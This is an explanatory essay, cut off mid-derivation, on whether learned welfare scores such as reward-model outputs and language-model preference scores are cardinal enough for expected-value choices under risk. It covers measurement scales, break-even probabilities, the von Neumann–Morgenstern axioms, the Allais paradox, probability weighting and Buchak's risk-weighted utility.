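# Are Learned Welfare Scores Cardinal Enough for Decisions under Risk?

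## What must a score tell us before its expected value means anything?

A learned welfare score is a statistical model's estimate of how good, or how preferred, an outcome is. The model's makers fit the scores to judgments from people or AI systems. Most of these judgments are comparisons, such as that one answer is better than another, or that one state of health is worse than another. A natural use of the scores is to choose between options whose results are uncertain. The standard rule in decision theory is to multiply the score of each possible outcome by its probability, add the products to get the option's expected score, and pick the option with the highest one. This rule requires the relative sizes of the differences between scores as well as their order, and comparisons alone may not determine those sizes.

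Suppose a model scores three outcomes 0, 5 and 10, and an agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. The lottery's expected score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the agent should take the certain 5. Squaring the scores gives 0, 25 and 100, which keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the lottery's expected score is now 40 against a certain 25, so the agent should gamble. If the judgments behind the scores fix only the order of the outcomes, both sets of scores fit those judgments equally well, and the data give no reason to prefer one choice over the other.

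The reversal can also occur when both options are risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two even-chance lotteries, one between outcomes scored 2 and 4, the other between outcomes scored 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but gives the second lottery the higher average, 5 against 3.

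### Ordinal and cardinal scales

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had failed for seven years to agree on whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes to the numbers leave the scale as useful as before.

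On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give the Mohs scale of mineral hardness and the Beaufort scale of wind as examples. An ordinal scale permits every monotone transformation, meaning any change that keeps the numbers in order, even if it alters the distances between them. Squaring is allowed if no score is negative (squaring −5 and 4 gives 25 and 16, which reverses their order). The change need not follow a formula, so replacing 1, 3, 5 and 7 with −5, 5, 289 and 993 is also allowed.

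On a cardinal scale, or interval scale, ratios of differences are meaningful as well as order, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit are examples. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" may be true in one system and false in the other, but "the rise from Monday to Tuesday was twice the rise from Tuesday to Wednesday" is either true in both or false in both. A cardinal scale permits only positive affine transformations, which multiply all scores by one positive constant and add another constant.

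Suppes and Zinnes turn this into a test of whether a numerical statement has any content. A statement is meaningful, on their definition, only if its truth or falsity survives every transformation that the scale permits. Comparisons between averages pass the test on a cardinal scale, and an expected score is an average with probabilities for weights. The proof takes one line. Let a lottery yield outcome *i*, with score *u*ᵢ, with probability *p*ᵢ, and replace each score *u*ᵢ by *a·u*ᵢ + *b*, where *a* is positive. Then

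Σ *p*ᵢ(*a·u*ᵢ + *b*) = *a* · Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every option's expected score undergoes the same change. The constant *b* drops out of any comparison between two options, and multiplying by a positive *a* cannot turn a larger number into a smaller one. An affine change therefore never reverses an expected-value comparison, while other monotone changes can, as the three outcomes of the opening example show:

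| Change to the scores | Worst, middle, best | Middle for certain | 40% lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 4 | Certainty |
| Double and add 3 (affine) | 3, 13, 23 | 13 | 11 | Certainty |
| Square root (monotone) | 0, 2.24, 3.16 | 2.24 | 1.26 | Certainty |
| Square (monotone) | 0, 25, 100 | 25 | 40 | Lottery |

We cannot tell a scale's type from its numbers alone. Suppes and Zinnes say that someone who knows only which number goes with which object cannot determine how far the assignment is unique without also knowing which facts about the objects the numbers have to reproduce. Two decimal places in a model's output are thus no evidence of cardinality. Stevens writes that if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values, "it is not even an interval scale". Success at predicting which of two outcomes a person will prefer is therefore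 no evidence of cardinality either, since the squared scores would predict just as well.

### The break-even probability

The information that separates the first scoring from the squared one fits into a single number. The break-even probability of a middle outcome is the chance of the best outcome (otherwise the worst) at which a lottery is exactly as good as the middle outcome for certain. Setting the two expected scores equal and solving for the chance gives

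break-even probability = (middle − worst) / (best − worst).

A lottery between the best and worst outcomes has the same expected score as the middle outcome when the chance of the best is 5/10, or 0.5, on the scores 0, 5 and 10, and 25/100, or 0.25, on the squared scores. A 40% chance lies between these values, so the lottery is worth taking on the squared scores but not on the original ones. With a 60% chance it is worth taking on both, and with a 10% chance on neither.

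Decision theorists also use the expected-value formula in reverse, to build a scale from choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. This method assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expectation. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem gives the conditions a person's preferences must meet for that assumption to describe them fairly.

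Affine changes don't alter the break-even probability, because the added constant cancels within each difference and the multiplier cancels in the ratio. Conversely, two scorings that agree on all the break-even probabilities differ by at most an affine change, because once the scores of the best and worst outcomes are fixed, the break-even probability of every other outcome determines its score. If two scorings disagree on even one of these probabilities, they will give opposite advice about any lottery whose chance of the best outcome lies between their two values. For ten outcomes with no ties, a scoring is cardinal exactly when it gets eight such probabilities right.

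A ranking alone does not determine any break-even probabilities. It requires only that the middle score lie between the other two, so its break-even probability can be anything above 0 and below 1. For example, raising the scores 0, 5 and 10 to a positive power *k* keeps their order but gives a break-even probability of 0.5 to the power *k*, which can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 depending on *k*.

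Knowing which gaps between scores are larger helps, though less than one might expect. With three outcomes, knowing that the upper gap exceeds the lower one shows only that the break-even probability is below one half. Suppes and Zinnes describe scales on which the order of the differences matters but their exact ratios do not, and give the example of replacing 1, 2, 4 and 8 with 1, 2, 5 and 15. The order of the gaps stays the same, but the break-even probability of the third outcome, measured against the lowest and the highest, drops from 3/7 (about 0.43) to 4/14 (about 0.29). A lottery with a 35% chance of the highest outcome, and otherwise the lowest, therefore changes from worse than the third outcome to better than it. The order of the gaps restricts the scores more tightly as the number of outcomes grows. With twenty or more outcomes, and no gap very large or very small compared with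 the rest, Suppes and Zinnes expect that order to come close to fixing an interval scale.

An approximate scale can be good enough. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores, that doing so often gives useful results, and that the resulting error depends on how unequal the true intervals are. In a choice under risk, a wrong break-even probability does harm only if the actual probability falls between the wrong value and the right one. The remaining questions are whether a learned score determines a break-even probability at all, and how close that value is to the right one.

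### Where learned scores come from

Several fields that have little contact with one another use learned welfare scores. A reward model is a network trained on judgments to give each of an AI system's responses a single score, which is then used to train the system or select its answers. Economists estimate health weights for states of health, commonly with full health at 1 and death at 0, to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. More recently, researchers have fitted scores to the choices language models make when asked which of two things they prefer.

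In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI systems on people's judgments, developers typically train a reward model on annotators' records of which of two responses is better. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that these records capture the direction of a preference but not its strength, meaning how much better one outcome is than another. Their example is an AI system that must choose between a safe action with consistently mediocre results and a risky one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the good result is only slightly better than the mediocre one, so that the correct break-even probability of the good result is 0.99. A score that ranked the three outcomes correctly but spaced them evenly would put that probability at 0.5, and an agent maximising its expected value would accept a 40% chance of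 catastrophe.

Language models' preference scores look more like measurements because they are published with signs and decimals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* lists average scores for kinds of conversation, from +2.30 for positive personal reflection through +0.70 for coding and debugging to −1.63 for jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its safety rules. According to Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, the researchers showed models pairs of conversation transcripts as if the models had taken part in them, asked which experience had made them "more happy / less sad", and fitted the scores to the answers. If these scores are cardinal, the break-even probability for coding is (0.70 + 1.63) / (2.30 + 1.63), or about 0.59. Applying an exponential function to every score keeps the list in the same order but changes that probability to about 0.19.

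The two lists may still not summarize the data equally well. A fitting procedure assumes a link function, a curve that turns a difference between scores into a probability of choice, and this assumption selects one spacing from all those that share the same order. It does not establish whether that spacing has any bearing on gambles, and none of the questions put to the models in this comparison task involved a gamble.

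### Distances, comparability and a zero point

So far we have considered only one scale and required that its distances carry information. People often also want welfare scores to be comparable between people and to have a zero point that separates good from bad, but cardinality provides neither.

In the holiday example, suppose that two travellers both place Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and that there is one ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok. On the 0-to-1 scale, the total is 1.75 whoever gets which ticket. But each traveller's unit was chosen arbitrarily. If we multiply the first traveller's scores by ten, that traveller's break-even probabilities stay the same, but the total becomes 10.75 if the first traveller goes to Cardiff and 8.5 if the second does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Cardiff may be a dream come true for one traveller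 and merely the best of a bad lot for the other, and that their choices between lotteries would not reveal this difference. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) states formally that when scores are cardinal but not comparable between people, each person's scores may undergo a separate affine change. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no satisfactory rule can build a social ranking out of individual orderings alone, and the paper recalls Amartya Sen's result that replacing the orderings with cardinal scores does not help as long as the scores remain incomparable between people.

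The kind of comparability a decision needs depends on the decision rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (is one person better off than another?) from comparisons of units (is one person's gain larger than another's loss?). A policy that maximises total welfare in a fixed population needs cardinal scores with a common unit. Each person's zero point can be arbitrary, because moving it adds the same constant to the total under every option. When outcomes are certain, a policy of making the worst-off person as well off as possible needs levels that are comparable between people, but not the sizes of the differences between them. Choosing the best of several certain outcomes for one person requires only a ranking of those outcomes.

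A zero point becomes necessary when options differ in how many people exist or how long they live. One person at 10 has a lower total than three people at 4 each, 10 against 12. Subtracting 2 from every score would not change how expected value ranks any one person's gambles, but it reverses the order of these totals, which become 8 and 6. Derek Parfit objected that maximising total welfare would rank an enormous population of lives barely above zero over a smaller one of excellent lives. That objection also makes sense only if zero marks something real. Years of life need a meaningful zero too. Ten years at a health weight of 0.5 count for less than six years at 1, but they count for more if 1 is added to both weights.

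Some uses of a score depend on where its zero is but not on the distances between values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of head-count measures of poverty, which record how many people fall below a line but not how far below it they are. The Center for AI Safety ranks language models by a measure of this type, the share of interactions that do not produce "confidently negative" experiences. Stretching the scores on either side of zero would not change such a count, so the ranking could be sound even if every distance on the scale were wrong.

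Choosing between gambles over outcomes on a single scale requires knowing the distances between scores, but not where zero is. An agent can still depend on the zero by accident if it accepts every gamble with a positive expected score, because adding a constant to all the scores can then change which gambles it accepts. It should instead compare the gamble's expected score with the score of what happens if it declines, which shifts by the same constant.

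## What does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem prove, and from what data?

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof about preferences between lotteries. If a person's preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, the outcomes can be scored so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected score. These scores, called the person's vNM utilities, form a cardinal scale. The theorem starts from a ranking of lotteries, which contains far more information than a ranking of outcomes, so it is misleading to say, as people often do, that it turns ordinal utility into cardinal utility.

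### The four axioms

Below, *A* ≻ *B* means the person prefers *A* to *B*, *A* ~ *B* means the person is indifferent between them, and *A* ≽ *B* means one or the other holds. The expression *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* stands for a lottery that yields *A* with probability *p* and *B* otherwise. Capital letters can stand for sure outcomes or for lotteries.

Completeness requires that for any *A* and *B*, either *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A*. The traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam must also rank a 30% chance of Cardiff against a 50% chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise in both cases. This is demanding because the axiom covers every possible lottery over the outcomes, including many that nobody will ever face. The game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms for that reason. The philosopher Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy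 of Risk*, finds it more compelling when the outcomes are similar, as pension plans are, than when they include both curing cancer and eradicating poverty.

Transitivity requires that if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*. The usual defence is the "money pump". Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If the traveller starts with a ticket to Amsterdam, they would swap it for Bangkok, swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay a little to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. The traveller now has the original ticket and less money, and could repeat the same trades.

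Continuity requires that if *A* ≻ *B* ≻ *C*, then some probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1 makes *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ~ *B*. This *p* is the break-even probability of *B*. The axiom rules out any outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people say they would not risk their lives for £10 at any odds. Stefánsson replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note, even though crossing carries a very small chance of being killed by a car.

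Independence requires that *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ≽ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, for every *C* and every *p* above 0. If a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, they must also prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home to a coin toss between Amsterdam and staying at home. How much they like staying at home doesn't matter, because that outcome is equally likely in both lotteries.

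The theorem also assumes that when a lottery's prizes are themselves lotteries, only the overall probabilities matter. A prize for throwing three heads in a row must be worth as much as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight balls. Stefánsson lists this as a fifth axiom, while other presentations build it into the definition of a lottery.

### Building the scale

The proof constructs the utilities. The best outcome, Cardiff, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, Amsterdam, gets 0. Every other outcome's utility is its break-even probability. Continuity guarantees that each of these probabilities exists. Bangkok's utility is 0.75, as before. If a fourth city, Dublin, has a break-even probability of 0.4, its utility is 0.4.

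So far these numbers only record the traveller's answers. The axioms make them predict choices that the traveller has not yet considered, such as the choice between an even chance of Bangkok or Dublin and a 55% chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam). Independence lets us replace Bangkok, inside the first lottery, with the 75% lottery that the traveller likes equally well, because the other half of the lottery stays the same. It lets us replace Dublin with its 40% lottery in the same way. The result is a two-stage lottery that can end only in Cardiff or Amsterdam, and its overall chance of Cardiff is

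0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575.

On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the probability of the best outcome in an equally good lottery between the best and worst outcomes.

The remaining step uses independence again to show that the traveller prefers a 57.5% chance of Cardiff to a 55% chance. The two lotteries share a 55% chance of Cardiff and a 42.5% chance of Amsterdam. They differ only in the remaining 2.5%, which yields Cardiff in one and Amsterdam in the other. The traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, and therefore prefers the lottery with the higher chance of Cardiff.

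The same indifferences show how far the scale is unique. Suppose that some other scale *v* also reproduces the traveller's preferences through its expected values. Any outcome *x* is exactly as good as a lottery with probability *u*(*x*) of the best outcome, so

*v*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) · *v*(best) + (1 − *u*(*x*)) · *v*(worst) = [*v*(best) − *v*(worst)] · *u*(*x*) + *v*(worst).

The bracket is a positive constant and the last term is another constant, so *v* is a positive affine transformation of *u*.

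### What the data must contain

The axioms add no information to a ranking of outcomes that are certain. Two travellers can satisfy all four axioms and rank the three cities in the same order, even though one has a break-even probability of 0.75 for Bangkok and the other 0.25. Only a question about a lottery would reveal this difference. The distances between utilities come from preferences between lotteries, so they can't be derived from the ranking alone.

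Real choices between lotteries also provide less than the theorem assumes, because the proof uses exact indifferences and a single choice gives only an inequality. If the traveller refuses to trade Bangkok for a 60% chance of Cardiff but accepts an 80% chance, the utility of Bangkok is between 0.6 and 0.8. Four more questions, each halving the interval, would narrow it to a width of 0.0125 if the traveller answers consistently.

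The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Without that assumption, a refusal to gamble could mean either that the middle outcome is nearly as good as the best one or that the person doubts the stated odds. Stefánsson notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a more ambitious result in 1926, which derives both a person's probabilities and utilities from the same preferences.

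The scale is "cardinal" only in a qualified sense. If we square the expected utility of every lottery on the 0-to-1 scale, the lotteries stay in the same order, so the squared numbers describe the person's preferences just as well, but they are no longer averages of the outcomes' scores. The scale is unique up to affine changes only among scales whose expected values reproduce the preferences. The economist William Baumol made a similar point in 1958, in a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, arguing that in the sense familiar to earlier economists the vNM index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure". Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". This definition leaves open whether utility also measures welfare.

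### How people depart from independence

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices that many people answer in a way that no vNM utilities can reproduce. The easiest way to see the structure is to imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
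| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel much the same and D has the larger prize. If winning nothing has utility 0, winning 500 million has utility 1, and winning 100 million has utility *m*, then preferring A to B means that *m* > 0.89*m* + 0.10, so *m* is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Preferring D to C means that 0.10 > 0.11*m*, so *m* is below 10/11. The two choices therefore imply incompatible ranges for the utility of 100 million.

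This pattern is much more common in some experiments than in others. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the highest, and when experimenters state the lotteries as plain lists of probabilities. In one of these experiments, which used large hypothetical prizes, 44% of 236 participants chose A and D, and only 7% made the opposite violation, choosing B and C. When the same researcher broke the choices into three steps, 11% chose A and D, 17% chose B and C, and 72% answered consistently with expected utility. In two laboratory groups with small prizes, more than nine in ten answered consistently. But B and C tend to outnumber A and D when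 the risky option moves equal amounts of probability from the middle prize to the highest and the lowest. In one such experiment, 44% of participants chose B and C and only 4% chose A and D. Small stakes therefore do not guarantee that people satisfy independence.

Allais also proposed a test for what is now called the common ratio effect. A person might take £3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of £4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so independence requires the same choice in both. McGranaghan and colleagues proposed asking people to value the options instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that the valuation method is biased when people's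 answers contain random variation. They applied a stricter test based on pairs of choices to existing data and found that the effect remains highly prevalent, which adds to the evidence from Allais's first example that people depart from independence.

### What this does to a measured utility

One way to describe such choices is that people respond to a weighted version of the stated probability. In prospect theory, the best-known model of this kind, the value of a lottery between a better gain *x* and a worse gain *y* is *w*(*p*)·*v*(*x*) + (1 − *w*(*p*))·*v*(*y*), where *v* gives the utility of an outcome and *w* is a weighting function. A common form of that function is

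*w*(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ).

The parameter γ measures how sensitive people are to changes in probability, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. If both equal 1, *w*(*p*) = *p* and the model reduces to expected utility. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. The average γ was 0.68 and the average δ was 0.98. With those values, people treat a 10% chance as if it were about 18%, and a 90% chance as if it were about 81%.

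This matters for the construction of the scale. Someone who weights probabilities and is indifferent between a middle outcome and a lottery with chance *p* of the best outcome must value the middle outcome at *w*(*p*), on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who assumes expected utility will record *p* instead. Using the average parameters, the two readings compare as follows:

| Break-even probability the person states | Utility if the person maximises expected utility | Utility if the person weights probabilities as in the average estimate |
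|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The error is small near one half, grows towards either end, and shrinks again close to the ends. An agent later choosing on this person's behalf between the middle outcome in the fourth row and an 85% chance of the best one would take the middle outcome if it used the uncorrected scale, but the lottery if it used the corrected one. This assumes that the person's weighting is a distortion and that the agent should use the true probabilities instead.

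Applying the average correction mechanically would be a mistake. Imai and colleagues found that the method of questioning predicts the estimates better than any other feature of the studies they examined. Methods that vary the probability within a list of choices tend to give a higher γ, and some give values above 1, which reverses the direction of the distortion. They note similar effects for questions that ask directly for a break-even probability, as the construction does. Over 90% of the estimates come from gambles for real or hypothetical money. The cause of the weighting is also disputed. Imai and colleagues cite experiments in which the same insensitivity appeared in tasks with no risk but similar complexity, and disappeared when people saw sample draws from lotteries whose odds they already knew. If these results hold, at least part of the curve reflects difficulty in processing the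 problem rather than a settled attitude to risk.

A different problem arises when researchers use small gambles to predict choices about large ones. Expected utility theory can explain why someone refuses a favourable gamble for money only by assuming that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation has implausible implications for larger stakes. As Stefánsson reports, someone who at every level of wealth refuses an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 must, to be consistent, also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount, however large. Many people would refuse the small gamble, but hardly any would refuse every version of the large one. A utility curve fitted to the small gamble can therefore match that choice perfectly and still imply absurd choices about the large one.

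### Should preferences obey the axioms?

None of this refutes the theorem, which only states what follows if preferences satisfy the axioms. Its defenders can say that the axioms describe how people should choose, even if people often fail to. Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility to cases without known probabilities, initially made the Allais choices himself. He then reasoned that tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize under A as under B, and the same prize under C as under D, so they should not affect either choice. On tickets 1 to 11, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage concluded that he had made a mistake and corrected it. Violations drop when experimenters break the choices into steps, which suggests that some other people would do the same.

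Another defence accepts the Allais choices but redescribes their outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed fortune may bring a disappointment that winning nothing in D does not. Then B's bad outcome is "nothing plus disappointment", and the preferences no longer violate independence. But if the value of an outcome depends on which option the person turned down to get it, a utility measured in one lottery may not apply to an outcome with the same description in another.

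Lara Buchak, a philosopher, accepts the choices as they stand and rejects the rule that people must weight each outcome by its probability. In Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, she adds an attitude to risk as a third component, alongside utilities and probabilities. Order the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The person is sure to get at least the worst outcome, and has some chance of each further improvement. Risk-weighted expected utility is

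*u*(*x*₁) + Σ *r*(probability of getting at least *x*ᵢ) · [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs from the second outcome upwards and *r* is the person's risk function, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

Buchak's example is a choice between a stable but dull job, with utility 4, and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would just prefer it. Now take a cautious person with *r*(*p*) = *p*². The guaranteed utility of 1 counts in full. The 80% chance of gaining at least 3 more has a weight of 0.64, the 30% chance of a further 2 has a weight of 0.09, and the 1% chance of a further 1 has a weight of 0.0001. The total is

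1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.10,

so this person takes the stable job. Someone with the same utilities who is drawn to risk, with *r*(*p*) = √*p*, values the start-up at 4.88. The same theory can reproduce the Allais choices. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a person prefers A to B and D to C whenever the utility of 100 million lies between about 0.33 and 0.83.

If Buchak is right, the break-even probability need not equal the utility of the middle outcome. For a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, the formula gives a utility of *r*(*p*), so a break-even probability of 0.9 implies a utility of 0.81 for the cautious person above and 0.9 for someone neutral about risk. The arithmetic resembles probability weighting, but on her view the person is making no mistake, and an adviser would have no reason to correct the attitude. Without some knowledge of *r*, a full list of break-even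 probabilities determines only the order of the utilities, because any increasing risk function would fit the same answers. However, Buchak proves that preferences satisfying her weaker axioms determine the risk function uniquely and the utilities up to a positive affine transformation. Separating the two requires a wider range of lotteries than the original construction needs.

According to Stefánsson, most economists still accept expected utility as the standard of rational choice, while Buchak's side has more support among philosophers. Critics say that people who follow her rule can end up with a sure loss across a series of choices, but Buchak argues that no such objection succeeds. *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) agrees that expected utility forbids some reasonable preferences, but objects that Buchak's theory violates "betweenness", the principle that someone indifferent between two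 options should also be indifferent to a random choice between them. Suppose the cautious person is indifferent between a middle outcome and a 50% chance of the best (otherwise the worst), so that the middle outcome has a utility of 0.25. Tossing a coin to decide between these two options gives a 75% chance of at least the middle outcome and a 25% chance of the best, which is worth 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75, or about 0.19. The cautious person would give something up to avoid the coin toss, whereas an expected-utility maximiser with the same break-even probability would be indifferent to it.

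## Is a utility that fits choices between gambles a measure of welfare?

People can compare improvements without thinking about chance. A traveller might say that going to Cardiff instead of Bangkok would be a bigger improvement than going to Dublin instead of Amsterdam. Such judgments compare strengths of preference, and enough of them can produce a cardinal scale, which decision theorists call *v*. The vNM utility of the last section, *u*, is also cardinal, but it comes from choices between lotteries. A consistent person's *u* and *v* put the outcomes in the same order but may space them differently, in which case at most one can be the right measure of how good the outcomes are for that person.

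### A cardinal scale without lotteries

Franz Alt showed in 1936 that comparisons of differences can yield a numerical scale, as Baccelli and Mongin (2016) recount in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, later gave another set of conditions for such a scale. Their eleven axioms concern a person's ranking of a set of outcomes and the person's judgments about which of two gaps between outcomes is larger.

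Four of the conditions require the ranking and the gap judgments to be complete and transitive. Two routine conditions require that the gap from *x* to *y* be as large as the gap from *y* to *x*, and that swapping an outcome for an equally good one change no gap. Another two connect the gaps to the ranking. If Bangkok ranks between Amsterdam and Cardiff, the gap from Amsterdam to Bangkok must be smaller than the gap from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Adjacent gaps must also add up, so if two adjacent gaps are each no larger than their counterparts in another pair, their combined gap is no larger either.

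The remaining three axioms require a rich supply of outcomes. Any two outcomes must have a midpoint, an outcome equally far from both. If one gap is smaller than another, some outcome inside the larger gap must mark off a stretch at least as big as the smaller gap. No gap may be infinitely larger than another, so the larger gap can always be cut into enough equal steps that each is no bigger than the smaller gap.

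If a person's judgments satisfy these axioms, there is a scale *v* that preserves the ranking and for which

|*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)| ≤ |*v*(*z*) − *v*(*w*)|

exactly when the gap between *x* and *y* is no larger than the gap between *z* and *w*. The scale is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Midpoints explain why the order of the gaps is enough here, although it was not enough for the four scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the first section. With the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, their midpoint must get 0.5, the midpoints of the two halves must get 0.25 and 0.75, and further halving fixes the rest as closely as we like. The price is that no short list of outcomes can satisfy the axioms exactly.

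The judgments can come from introspection, and Suppes and Winet saw "little reason to be ashamed" of that in welfare economics. They also proposed ways of inferring these judgments from choices. For example, an experimenter gives someone a toaster and a waxer, then offers to exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The exchange the person picks should be the larger improvement. This works only if the appliances neither complement nor replace one another, since otherwise the value of the waffle iron depends on what else the person owns. According to Baccelli and Mongin, Suppes never ran such an experiment.

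### One traveller, two scales

There is a tempting shortcut from gambles to strengths. In the last section, the traveller's vNM utilities were 0 for Amsterdam, 0.4 for Dublin, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. This traveller prefers a coin toss between Bangkok and Dublin, with an expected utility of 0.575, to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with 0.5. Rearranging the inequality gives

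*u*(Dublin) − *u*(Amsterdam) > *u*(Cardiff) − *u*(Bangkok).

It's natural to conclude that moving from Amsterdam to Dublin is a bigger improvement for the traveller than moving from Bangkok to Cardiff. But nobody has asked the traveller that question. Suppose that someone does, and that the answers to this and many similar questions produce the scale *v* below:

| City | Strength scale *v* | vNM utility *u* = √*v* | Chances of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam) that the traveller refuses despite a higher expected *v* |
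|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0 | – |
| Dublin | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.40 |
| Bangkok | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 1 | – |

On the strength scale, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is the largest of the three and the step from Amsterdam to Dublin is the smallest. The utility scale reverses this order. Yet the traveller satisfies all the vNM axioms and all the axioms about gaps. The traveller prefers Bangkok to a 60% chance of Cardiff, although the gamble's expected *v* is 0.60 and Bangkok's *v* is only 0.56. An adviser who knew all the traveller's strengths of preference and maximised their expected value would wrongly choose the gamble.

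In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg objected to equating the two scales because they measure different things. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) reports his argument that the axioms for strength of preference contain no element of risk, so they cannot determine how someone will treat a lottery. The same paper cites Sarin's result that choices between coin tosses reveal strength of preference only if the person's comparisons of improvements in one possible state of the world never depend on what happens in the others. The vNM independence axiom is weaker than this condition. It requires that Cardiff remain better than Bangkok on heads whatever happens on tails, but it doesn't require the strength of that preference to stay the same.

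### Relative risk aversion

The usual definition of risk aversion mixes the two scales. In Dyer and Sarin's example, someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin toss between eight oranges and none. The coin toss yields four on average, so economists would call this person risk averse. But the first three oranges may be worth as much to the person as the next five. Three oranges would then lie halfway between none and eight in strength of preference, and the indifference would reflect a declining appetite for oranges, with no effect from risk. Dyer and Sarin call such a person "relatively risk neutral".

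Their measure compares the midpoint in strength of preference between the two prizes of a coin toss with the certain outcome that the person finds exactly as good as the toss. If the midpoint is better, the person is relatively risk averse. For the oranges, the two outcomes are the same. The traveller is relatively risk averse, because the midpoint between Cardiff and Amsterdam has a *v* of 0.5, but the traveller would accept an outcome with a *v* of only 0.25 in place of the toss, since √0.25 = 0.5.

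For quantities such as money, the same comparison can be made at each amount *x*. The standard measure of risk aversion is *r*(*x*) = −*u*″(*x*)/*u*′(*x*), which is positive when the utility curve bends downwards. Dyer and Sarin define *m*(*x*) = −*v*″(*x*)/*v*′(*x*) in the same way for the strength scale, so that *m* records how fast the appetite for more declines. A person is relatively risk averse where *r* exceeds *m*. Treating *u* as a function of *v* and differentiating twice gives

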